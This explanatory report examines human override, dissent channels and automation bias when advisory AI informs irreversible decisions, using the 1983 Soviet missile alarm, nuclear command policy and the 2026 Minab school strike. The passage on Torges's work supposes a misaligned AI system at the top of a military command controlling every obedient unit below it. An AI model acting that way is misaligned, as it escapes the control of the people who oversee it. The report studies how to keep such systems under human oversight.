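# Human override and protected dissent when AI systems recommend irreversible actions

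## Advisory AI, irreversible actions and human objection

An advisory AI system gives a recommendation, ranking, score or assessment that a person uses to make a decision. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, police forces to estimate who will reoffend, and armies to identify targets. Only people act on the output. A surgeon operates or a commander orders the strike, and each is formally free to refuse.

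That freedom matters most when the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo or compensate for its main harm if it proves mistaken. The strike on a school at Minab in Iran was irreversible, and so is the removal of a healthy organ. Lawmakers have relied on the human decision-maker as the safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The safeguard works only if somebody doubts the recommendation and the doubt reaches someone who can still stop the action.

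### From data to action

A hypothetical patient has a suspicious lump. A laboratory scans a slide of the tissue, and the hospital's software feeds the image and the patient's record to a model. The model estimates a 93% probability that the lump is malignant and recommends surgery. A pathologist checks this output against the slide. The surgeon then decides to operate, with the patient's consent, and removes the organ. Until the removal, anyone involved can still change the outcome. Afterwards, re-examining the slide can only reveal a mistake.

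Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, distinguish advisory AI, where a person decides every case, from deferral, where a system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. They also point out that experts have to spend time and effort reconciling a recommendation with their own judgment when the two conflict, but not when they agree.

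With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) contrasts this with a human on the loop, who watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. An advisory system always has a human in the loop, but that person's time and evidence can range from an hour with the slide under a microscope to forty seconds with a number on a screen.

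### Formal authority and practical control

The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on information, so managers who are short of time and know less than their subordinates tend to approve what the subordinates propose. The theory concerns people in firms, but it carries over easily to AI advice. A surgeon who has seen only the 93% figure keeps the right to refuse but has very little information on which to base a refusal.

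The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on data such as age, education and work history. The group determined how much support each person got. The profile was meant as advice, and the software let clerks accept or refuse it. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if anyone questioned it later. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. It is therefore hard to read the other 99% as agreement, although good profiles could also produce a low refusal rate.

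The European Union paper calls this "quasi-automation". It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system is making the decisions, and to design oversight accordingly.

AI advice can also have a partial influence. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. After seeing it, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who revised moved toward the advice. Yet the final portfolios of the two groups differed by only about 37% as much as the recommendations did, because people blended the advice with their own view. They could do this with a portfolio, but a decision about whether to amputate has no middle option, so advice of the same strength either changes the decision or has no effect on it.

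### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Permanence should affect a decision only when it comes with serious harm, which is why the definition above is limited to an action's main harm. In one sense every act is irreversible, since time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an afternoon spent playing tennis, which cannot be recovered. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it calls for no special precautions.

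Irreversibility changes the value of waiting. Sunstein sets out the argument that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974 about a redwood forest. If the authorities spare the forest now, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't undo logging. As long as they are unsure what the forest is worth, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep both choices open. Fisher later specified that the argument holds when costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

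The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of a similar forest. If the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320, against 140 for clearing it later. If it proves ordinary, clearing it yields 140, against 60 for preserving it. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, while a planner who commits today must choose one course for both. *Metis AI* (2026) applies the point to AI systems. A system that optimises expected value as a one-shot calculation will undervalue the chance to choose later and tend to commit too early.

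The same reasoning fits a single recommendation. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the recommendation is right 90% of the time, that a right action is worth 10, and that a wrong one costs 200. A review costs 1 in delay, catches 80% of errors and wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions. The average values are:

- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11
- Doing nothing: 0
- Reviewing first: 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 − 1 = 8.55 − 4 − 1 = 3.55

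A system that is right nine times in ten therefore does more harm than good if people simply follow it. Its accuracy would have to exceed about 95% for that to be worthwhile. Reviewing its recommendations first turns the loss into a gain, and remains better than doing nothing unless the loss from delay exceeds 4.55. These results depend on the loss of 200 from a mistake that can't be reversed. If people could correct a mistake at a loss of 10, acting at once would be better than reviewing first, with a value of 8 rather than 7.35.

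*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that a decision should be reviewed only when review has a lower expected loss than acting without it, counting both the resources the review uses and the reviewer's own errors. Reviewers who cannot look at every case should take those where review reduces the expected loss most, which, other things being equal, are the cases where an error would do the most harm.

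The 80% is the least reliable figure. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says human review "isn't a fixed safety multiplier", because detection varies with workload, incentives and the information accompanying the output. In the example, the review is worse than doing nothing if the catch rate is below about 62%.

Delay can also do serious harm. A bleeding patient may die while a reviewer studies the case. The delay is then as irreversible as the operation, and doing nothing is no longer worth 0. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where any choice can lead to irreversible losses, and Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that an added layer of review may hold up emergency medical decisions. Rereading the same score gives a reviewer no new information, and the OECD chapter notes that waiting gains nothing when no better information is coming.

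### Where an objection can fail

An objection can fail at four points before it stops an action. This division is a way to sort the cases in the sections below and does not come from the literature.

The pathologist may never form an objection, because they read "93%" before looking at the slide and then saw what they expected to see. Or they may have a doubt but keep quiet, as the Polish clerks had reason to do. If they do voice the doubt, it may sit in a comment field that the surgeon's screen doesn't show. The surgeon may also read the comment and go ahead without weighing it, because the operating theatre is ready and the number is high.

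Suppression of dissent here means any process, intended or not, that stops a relevant objection at one of these points. A badly designed screen can stop an objection as thoroughly as a threatening manager can.

The grading of British school exams in 2020 resembles the later failures. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Union paper, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group could offer criticism but had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

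### Automation bias

When people never think to object to an AI system's recommendation, they write no memo or complaint, so these cases tend not to appear in field records. Researchers can detect them in experiments, which point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss errors that it does not flag.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions on which the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 participants, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to the advice cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence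 from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

Many objections start with someone admitting "I don't know", so people who have replaced that admission with a confident wrong answer have no basis left for objecting. The study used film trivia, very small stakes and advice chosen to be wrong. The effect may well run in the same direction in a hospital or a headquarters, but its size would probably differ.

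Training may reduce people's tendency to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 comparable members of the public identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, then showed them a recommendation. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The study also classed about 45% of trials in each group as rejections of correct advice, although its measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

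Rejecting a machine's output can also be a fatal error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner in 1988 and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathologists. Time pressure did not make the bias more common, though it may have made it more severe. That rate would be tolerable in work that somebody checks again later, but much less so just before surgery.

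People learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out its advice is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that an AI assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, compared with 21% when they saw the right answer after each question. With an irreversible action, the feedback comes after the harm, if it comes at all.

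### Override, independent review, dissent channel and kill switch

People who want to stop a mistaken action have four instruments, which differ in who holds them and in how much they stop.

| Safeguard | What it is | Who uses it | When | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A decision to reject or change what the system recommends | A person with the authority to decide | After the output, before the action | One recommendation |
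| Independent review | A check that uses evidence other than the system's output | People who do not answer to those proposing the action | Before the action | One proposed action, if the reviewers can block it |
| Dissent channel | A set route for an expert's objection to someone able to act on it, with protection for the expert | An expert who lacks the authority to override | As soon as the expert has a doubt | Nothing directly; the recipient has to act |
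| Kill switch | A means of stopping a system, or barring its use, quickly and without its cooperation | Whoever controls the system or its use | When the fault lies in the system itself | The system, and with it every further recommendation |

The European Union paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the agency to reject it, and intentions that fit the role. Small obstacles also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort.

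Independent review is the natural remedy when nobody has formed an objection, because it does not depend on anyone near the system already having a doubt. However, the reviewers have to look at the slide before they see the 93%, or they are open to the same bias as the pathologist. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when the human and the AI judge independently and their answers are combined afterwards.

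A dissent channel serves the junior pathologist who has doubts about an operation but no power to cancel it. Without protection, people will not use the channel, for the same reason that the Polish clerks did not refuse a profile. Objections also need to reach someone who can halt the action.

A kill switch works on a larger scale, letting a hospital withdraw a model from every ward on the same day if it finds that the model misreads one type of tissue. This comes too late for any patient who has already lost an organ, and it removes the model's sound recommendations along with the bad ones.

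## The Soviet missile alarm of 1983 and human control of nuclear decisions

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, then reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false, and no missile arrived. The warning system, Oko, did the job of an advisory AI system, though it was not AI in the present sense. The irreversible action in question was a nuclear strike.

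### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Oko's satellites watched the American missile fields, and its designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. Petrov's job, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, was to monitor the system and report any sign of a strike to his superiors. Russia Matters says he had 10 minutes to decide, while Smithsonian Magazine says he held out for 25.

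Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. The main one was that it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American first strike to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual. Because the radar could not see beyond the horizon, the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first but grew stronger with every minute. Petrov gave these explanations later, and he made no entry in the duty log that night.

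None of Petrov's three reasons came from Oko's output. He had them because his background was unusual for an officer on that shift. As deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, he spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, and he took regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with how the system behaved, so he knew its weaknesses. Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss* notes that the Soviet military put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. An officer who knew only the procedure might have had no reason to doubt the warning.

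Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that lined up with the satellites' orbits. Engineers dealt with the fault by checking Oko's signals against a satellite in a different orbit.

American forces had a similar false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported the rising moon as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters had good reason to doubt it, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In both cases, a natural event that the designers of a new sensor had not allowed for triggered the alarm, and people rejected it partly because of information that the sensor could not provide.

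### How close the alarm came to a launch

In the popular account, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits his decision with preventing a retaliatory attack on the United States and its allies. This account assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning, firing its missiles before any American missiles landed.

Research on Soviet nuclear forces suggests otherwise. Soviet planners had built those forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, partly because geography left them too little time to respond faster. During the 1980s they were moving towards launching surviving missiles during an attack, but this also required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. A satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff and the political leadership to issue a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate.

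Petrov was also only the first of several human checks. Oko sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three levels of assessment above the bunker: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Any of them could have noticed that radar showed no missiles.

These layers made a launch unlikely, but they were not fully independent of Petrov. If he, the officer who knew the system best, had confirmed the alarm, everyone above him would have started from that confirmation. The alarm also came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the leadership feared an American surprise attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, thought that a confirmed warning could have tempted Soviet leaders to strike first. False warnings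 can also reach national leaders. In January 1995, an alarm set off by a Norwegian research rocket reached the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and put Russian nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes.

Petrov stopped a serious error at the lowest level, where somebody had the knowledge to recognise it. The evidence doesn't establish the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war, because nobody can say what would have happened otherwise.

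Petrov had no power to override anything. He could only tell his superiors that he did not believe the alarm, and accounts differ on when, or even whether, he did so that night. General Yuri Votintsev, who says he was the first to hear Petrov's report, praised him and, by Petrov's account, promised him a reward. Petrov never received it. His superiors instead reprimanded him for the missing log entry and later moved him to a less sensitive post. He retired early but denied being forced out. Petrov said he went unrewarded because the incident had exposed faults in Oko, and rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the system. His objection got through, but his treatment gave the next officer on that shift little reason to object as he had.

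### What an alarm is worth

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because nuclear attacks are extremely rare and even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack during any one shift is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 quiet shift in 1,000. Over ten million shifts there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also sound on about 10,000 of the quiet shifts. An alarm would therefore mean an attack in 99 cases out of roughly 10,100, or about 1% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

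P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The chance of an attack before the alarm is called the prior or base rate. People who hear that a system "detects 99% of attacks" easily but mistakenly assume that 99% of its alarms are real.

A modern model that prints a probability can make the confusion worse. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of real launches and false signals, it has in effect learned a prior of one half, and it would report a 99.9% probability of attack for the same alarm. That figure would be correct for the training data but about a hundred times too high in the bunker. The person reading it can make little use of it without knowing which prior went into it.

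The prior probability of an attack rises in a crisis, so the same alarm is then more likely to be real. The table adds a second sensor, a radar that detects 95% of attacks, gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, and makes its errors independently of the satellites.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After a satellite alarm | If the radar then shows nothing | If the radar also reports missiles |
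|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 33% | 99.99% |

Nobody can measure the prior probability of a nuclear attack, so an officer who thinks war improbable and a leader who has expected it for two years can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm. Tension therefore makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the equipment works as before.

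The second sensor helps greatly to settle such a disagreement. If radar detects nothing, the figure in the middle row falls from 50% to 5%, which is roughly what happened to Petrov during the alarm. But the second sensor helps this much only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If a second program merely reanalyses the satellite image, sunlight on clouds may cause the same error in both, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

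A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike may feel unable to wait for radar to confirm an attack. The Soviet Union had planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it could remain unsure for longer.

### The case for AI in early warning

Better data could make nuclear decisions safer, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might help. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest an equipment fault. Technical failures have caused several past nuclear alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

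The arithmetic supports this case up to a point. With the figures used above, cutting false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the chance that an alarm in a calm period is real from 1% to about 9%. Another tenfold cut raises it to 50%. There would then be a hundredth as many false alarms for somebody to mishandle, but half of the alarms in calm periods would still be false.

Agahi replies that detecting a launch is a different task from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Khrushchev's presence in New York was context of this kind. So was Petrov's belief about how a first strike would look, which came from his training and from thinking about what an enemy would want to achieve.

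Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test their software on data from missile tests and simulations. Such software may handle familiar false alarms well but still fail on the first one of a new type, as the 1960 and 1983 alarms both were.

Fewer false alarms could also leave staff more open to automation bias, because people whose system has been right for years would have less practice in doubting it. Staff who had seen Oko fail were ready to believe that it had failed again. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, found a related worry in interviews with 32 experts, which was that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI and other new technologies make the information reaching that human less reliable.

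The case for AI seems strongest when it checks the sensors, for instance by reporting that a satellite's readings look like a malfunction. The case is weaker when the system also assesses what the other side intends.

### The American and Chinese statements on human control

Governments have so far made promises about the launch decision itself. In 2022 the United States became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make human control official policy. Its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

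American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, but Pranay Vaddi, then the senior official for arms control at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

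The shared sentence is narrower than the American one because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the work of informing that decision. AI may still detect a launch, judge whether it is real, estimate where the missiles will land and rank the possible responses. This omission is partly deliberate. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on the American policy, told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to read it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and communications altogether, because AI would greatly benefit early warning. He thinks the restriction should apply to the decision to use the weapons.

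The Soviet arrangements of 1983 would have satisfied the 2024 statement, because humans controlled the launch decision throughout and would still have controlled it if every officer in the chain had believed Oko. An article in War on the Rocks likewise argues that, today, keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches, which can also come from changes to how people reach their decisions.

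The statement also has no means of verification. Each government keeps its military uses of AI secret, and the text does not specify how much time, evidence or expertise the humans in control must have. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that would turn the broad principle into working safeguards. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2026, consider the statement a valuable first step but think much work remains.

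Leaders gave up little by pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such decisions with anyone or anything. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

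### American law and practice in 2026

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It covers how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are validated, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions. The section also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks and planning, but it creates no review, reporting duty or penalty.

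A 2024 national security memorandum went further and prohibited AI-controlled nuclear launches, according to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. A later president can withdraw a memorandum without Congress's approval, so a ban in statute would be more durable.

Congress came closer to such a ban in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Under the committee's draft, a president could still receive a list of targets that software had drawn up, with perhaps a few minutes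 to question it.

Other parts of the draft, on autonomous weapons and military AI generally, deal more directly with override. Systems would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. A rule like that would have required officials to report an incident like Petrov's even if it was embarrassing.

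None of this was law in early December 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's. The Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran, not to anything involving AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the two chambers had not yet negotiated a final text by mid-November. Senators were still asking for changes in December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

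The Pentagon has not made AI in nuclear operations a priority. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the subject is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. That leaves time to settle the rules before the systems are in use.

### Two-person rules and checks on the commander

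Nuclear forces guard against a single person's mistake or malice with the two-person rule, which requires two members of a launch crew to act before a weapon can be fired. Electronic locks on the weapons add a further barrier. According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, the American rule binds the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, but the president alone can authorise nuclear use and needs nobody else's agreement. The defence secretary passes on the order and cannot veto it. The rule therefore prevents an unauthorised launch but not an authorised launch based on a false alarm.

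*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, takes up this difference for machines that carry out orders rather than give advice. Torges argues that officers in a human army mostly obey but have a little room to question or delay an order, or to refuse one that is plainly unlawful, and that this stops a bad order from spreading to the whole force. If autonomous systems replace the officers and obey perfectly, a single hacked computer, disloyal insider or misaligned system at the top could control everything below.

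Nuclear states have faced a similar concentration of power, and Torges draws three safeguards from their experience. Integrity of command uses measures such as cryptographic authentication to ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach and avoids weaknesses shared by the whole force, to limit the damage from a single breach. Soundness of command tests the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

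Torges expects leaders to adopt integrity and containment willingly, because both protect their control against outsiders and faulty machines. Soundness of command limits leaders, so they often resist it, and it usually cannot exist without their agreement. The American arrangements fit this argument because they place strict checks on the crews and none on the president. The pledges on human control also fit, because they keep machines away from the leader's decision without adding limits on the leader.

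There are possible reasons besides self-interest to resist requiring a second approval. It takes time, and an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the person who has to give it. These objections are serious when missiles are in the air, since a decision to launch on warning may have to come within minutes, but they are much weaker in a slower crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may sometimes have days or weeks to deliberate, and requiring a second person's consent in those cases would have little downside.

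A second signature also adds little if both leaders have read the same AI assessment, since they could approve the same mistake. In 1983 an officer at the bottom of the chain of command had the useful knowledge because he understood the software, and soundness of command in Torges's sense would not by itself have ensured that his superiors received it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes the importance of people in nuclear command the first of its five principles. If software takes over assessment at the levels between the sensor and the leader, the leader can still refuse to launch, but fewer people like Petrov will be there to give a reason for refusing.

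## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American planners had listed the site as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. An American intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the planners never received the analyst's note.

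That spring the American military also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. Officials discovered that the report was false when aircraft were already in the air.

Much of the evidence on both cases comes from anonymous officials talking to journalists. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab and did not respond to CNN's questions about the ship.

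### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base and had once been part of the same compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website.

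None of this was secret, but planners work from a target list, and a site can stay on that list for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) uses interviews with former officials to describe the usual procedure. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets selected in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Military lawyers check the list closely. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison for the Minab strike.

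In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to MIDB, the official database planners use to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry in MIDB.

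The analyst recorded a doubt, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The strength of the objection is less clear. Press accounts describe a note about changes to the site, but Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence "warned that it should be removed", which would be a much firmer warning.

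### Maven and the first thousand targets

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. According to Military Times, it also classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts a legal justification for each strike. It uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank the targets (the later section on kill switches covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon). Maven is an advisory system, as this report uses the term, because a commander makes the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

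*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack, and The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, reports that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days.

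Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using such systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. Used this way, a system makes it easier to add a target to the list, but not to find out what is in the building now, unless somebody has built it to do that too.

Investigators found that CENTCOM personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Outlook India. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff were counting on a check that did not exist. Experiments that test wrong advice don't capture this form of automation bias well, because the staff could be misled without any false output from Maven about the school. They took the lack of a warning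 as a sign that the data were sound.

The wrong label was already in the database, and nobody has suggested that Maven's software mistook the school for a naval base in a photograph. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is still worrying for other targets. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put it at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

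### The alerts that commanders bypassed

A second warning did reach people who could act on it. The Pentagon's target-development software flagged records that were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any flagged target before it could go on the strike list, according to Antena 3. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some flagged targets anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said it had contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to KEYT.

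Here officers set aside a machine's correct caution, much as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. People who discuss human oversight usually imagine a person rejecting a machine's bad recommendation instead. The rule requiring a senior officer's approval worked as its designers intended, but it did not make that officer look at the site.

The commanders had some reasons. Analysts could not refresh every record before the war began, so they started with mobile targets and those they thought most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that fixed sites were a lower priority and stayed largely unverified. This order made sense for protecting American troops and because records of mobile targets go out of date fastest. Much of the remaining intelligence was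 more than ten years old, so the alert must have appeared on many targets, and an officer who saw it repeatedly would have learned little from it about Minab in particular.

The order makes less sense given the harm a mistake can do. An attacker usually loses little by waiting a day or a week to strike a fixed building, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong one. The argument for waiting from the redwood example applies almost exactly. Commanders may have wanted to hit everything at once for surprise, though CNN's sources mention only the rush to supply targets.

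Checking the records would have taken work, but it was perhaps feasible. In a hypothetical case where 500 records carried an alert and each took an hour to check, fifty analysts could have finished in one ten-hour day. The difficulty may have been finding fifty analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

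American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether CENTCOM did.

### The cuts to civilian-harm review

CENTCOM had a civilian-harm mitigation team whose job was to ask who might be inside a building. The Pentagon had set up such teams to assess the risk to civilians before an attack and to study the damage afterwards. About 200 people once worked on this across the military, including roughly 30 at a central office, according to ProPublica reporting relayed by Straight Arrow News. Under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon eliminated around 90% of the mission. CENTCOM's team reportedly fell from ten people to one, although the command later refilled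 a few posts.

Bloomberg reported that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. One person working through 1,000 targets in five twelve-hour days would have had 3.6 minutes per target, which would have made careful review hard. Ten people sharing the same list would have had 36 minutes per target, enough time to open a recent satellite image or search for the school's name.

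A full team might still have missed the error. It could have received the same database entry as everyone else and concluded that a naval base contained no civilians. But its members would have started with a different question. An imagery specialist checks that the building in the picture matches the one on the list, whereas a civilian-harm adviser asks who goes there during the day, which is much harder to answer from the old record alone.

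### Five reviewers and one record

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab site. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high at every stage, according to officials familiar with the investigation. Five layers of human review would have been strong protection if the reviewers had made their mistakes independently.

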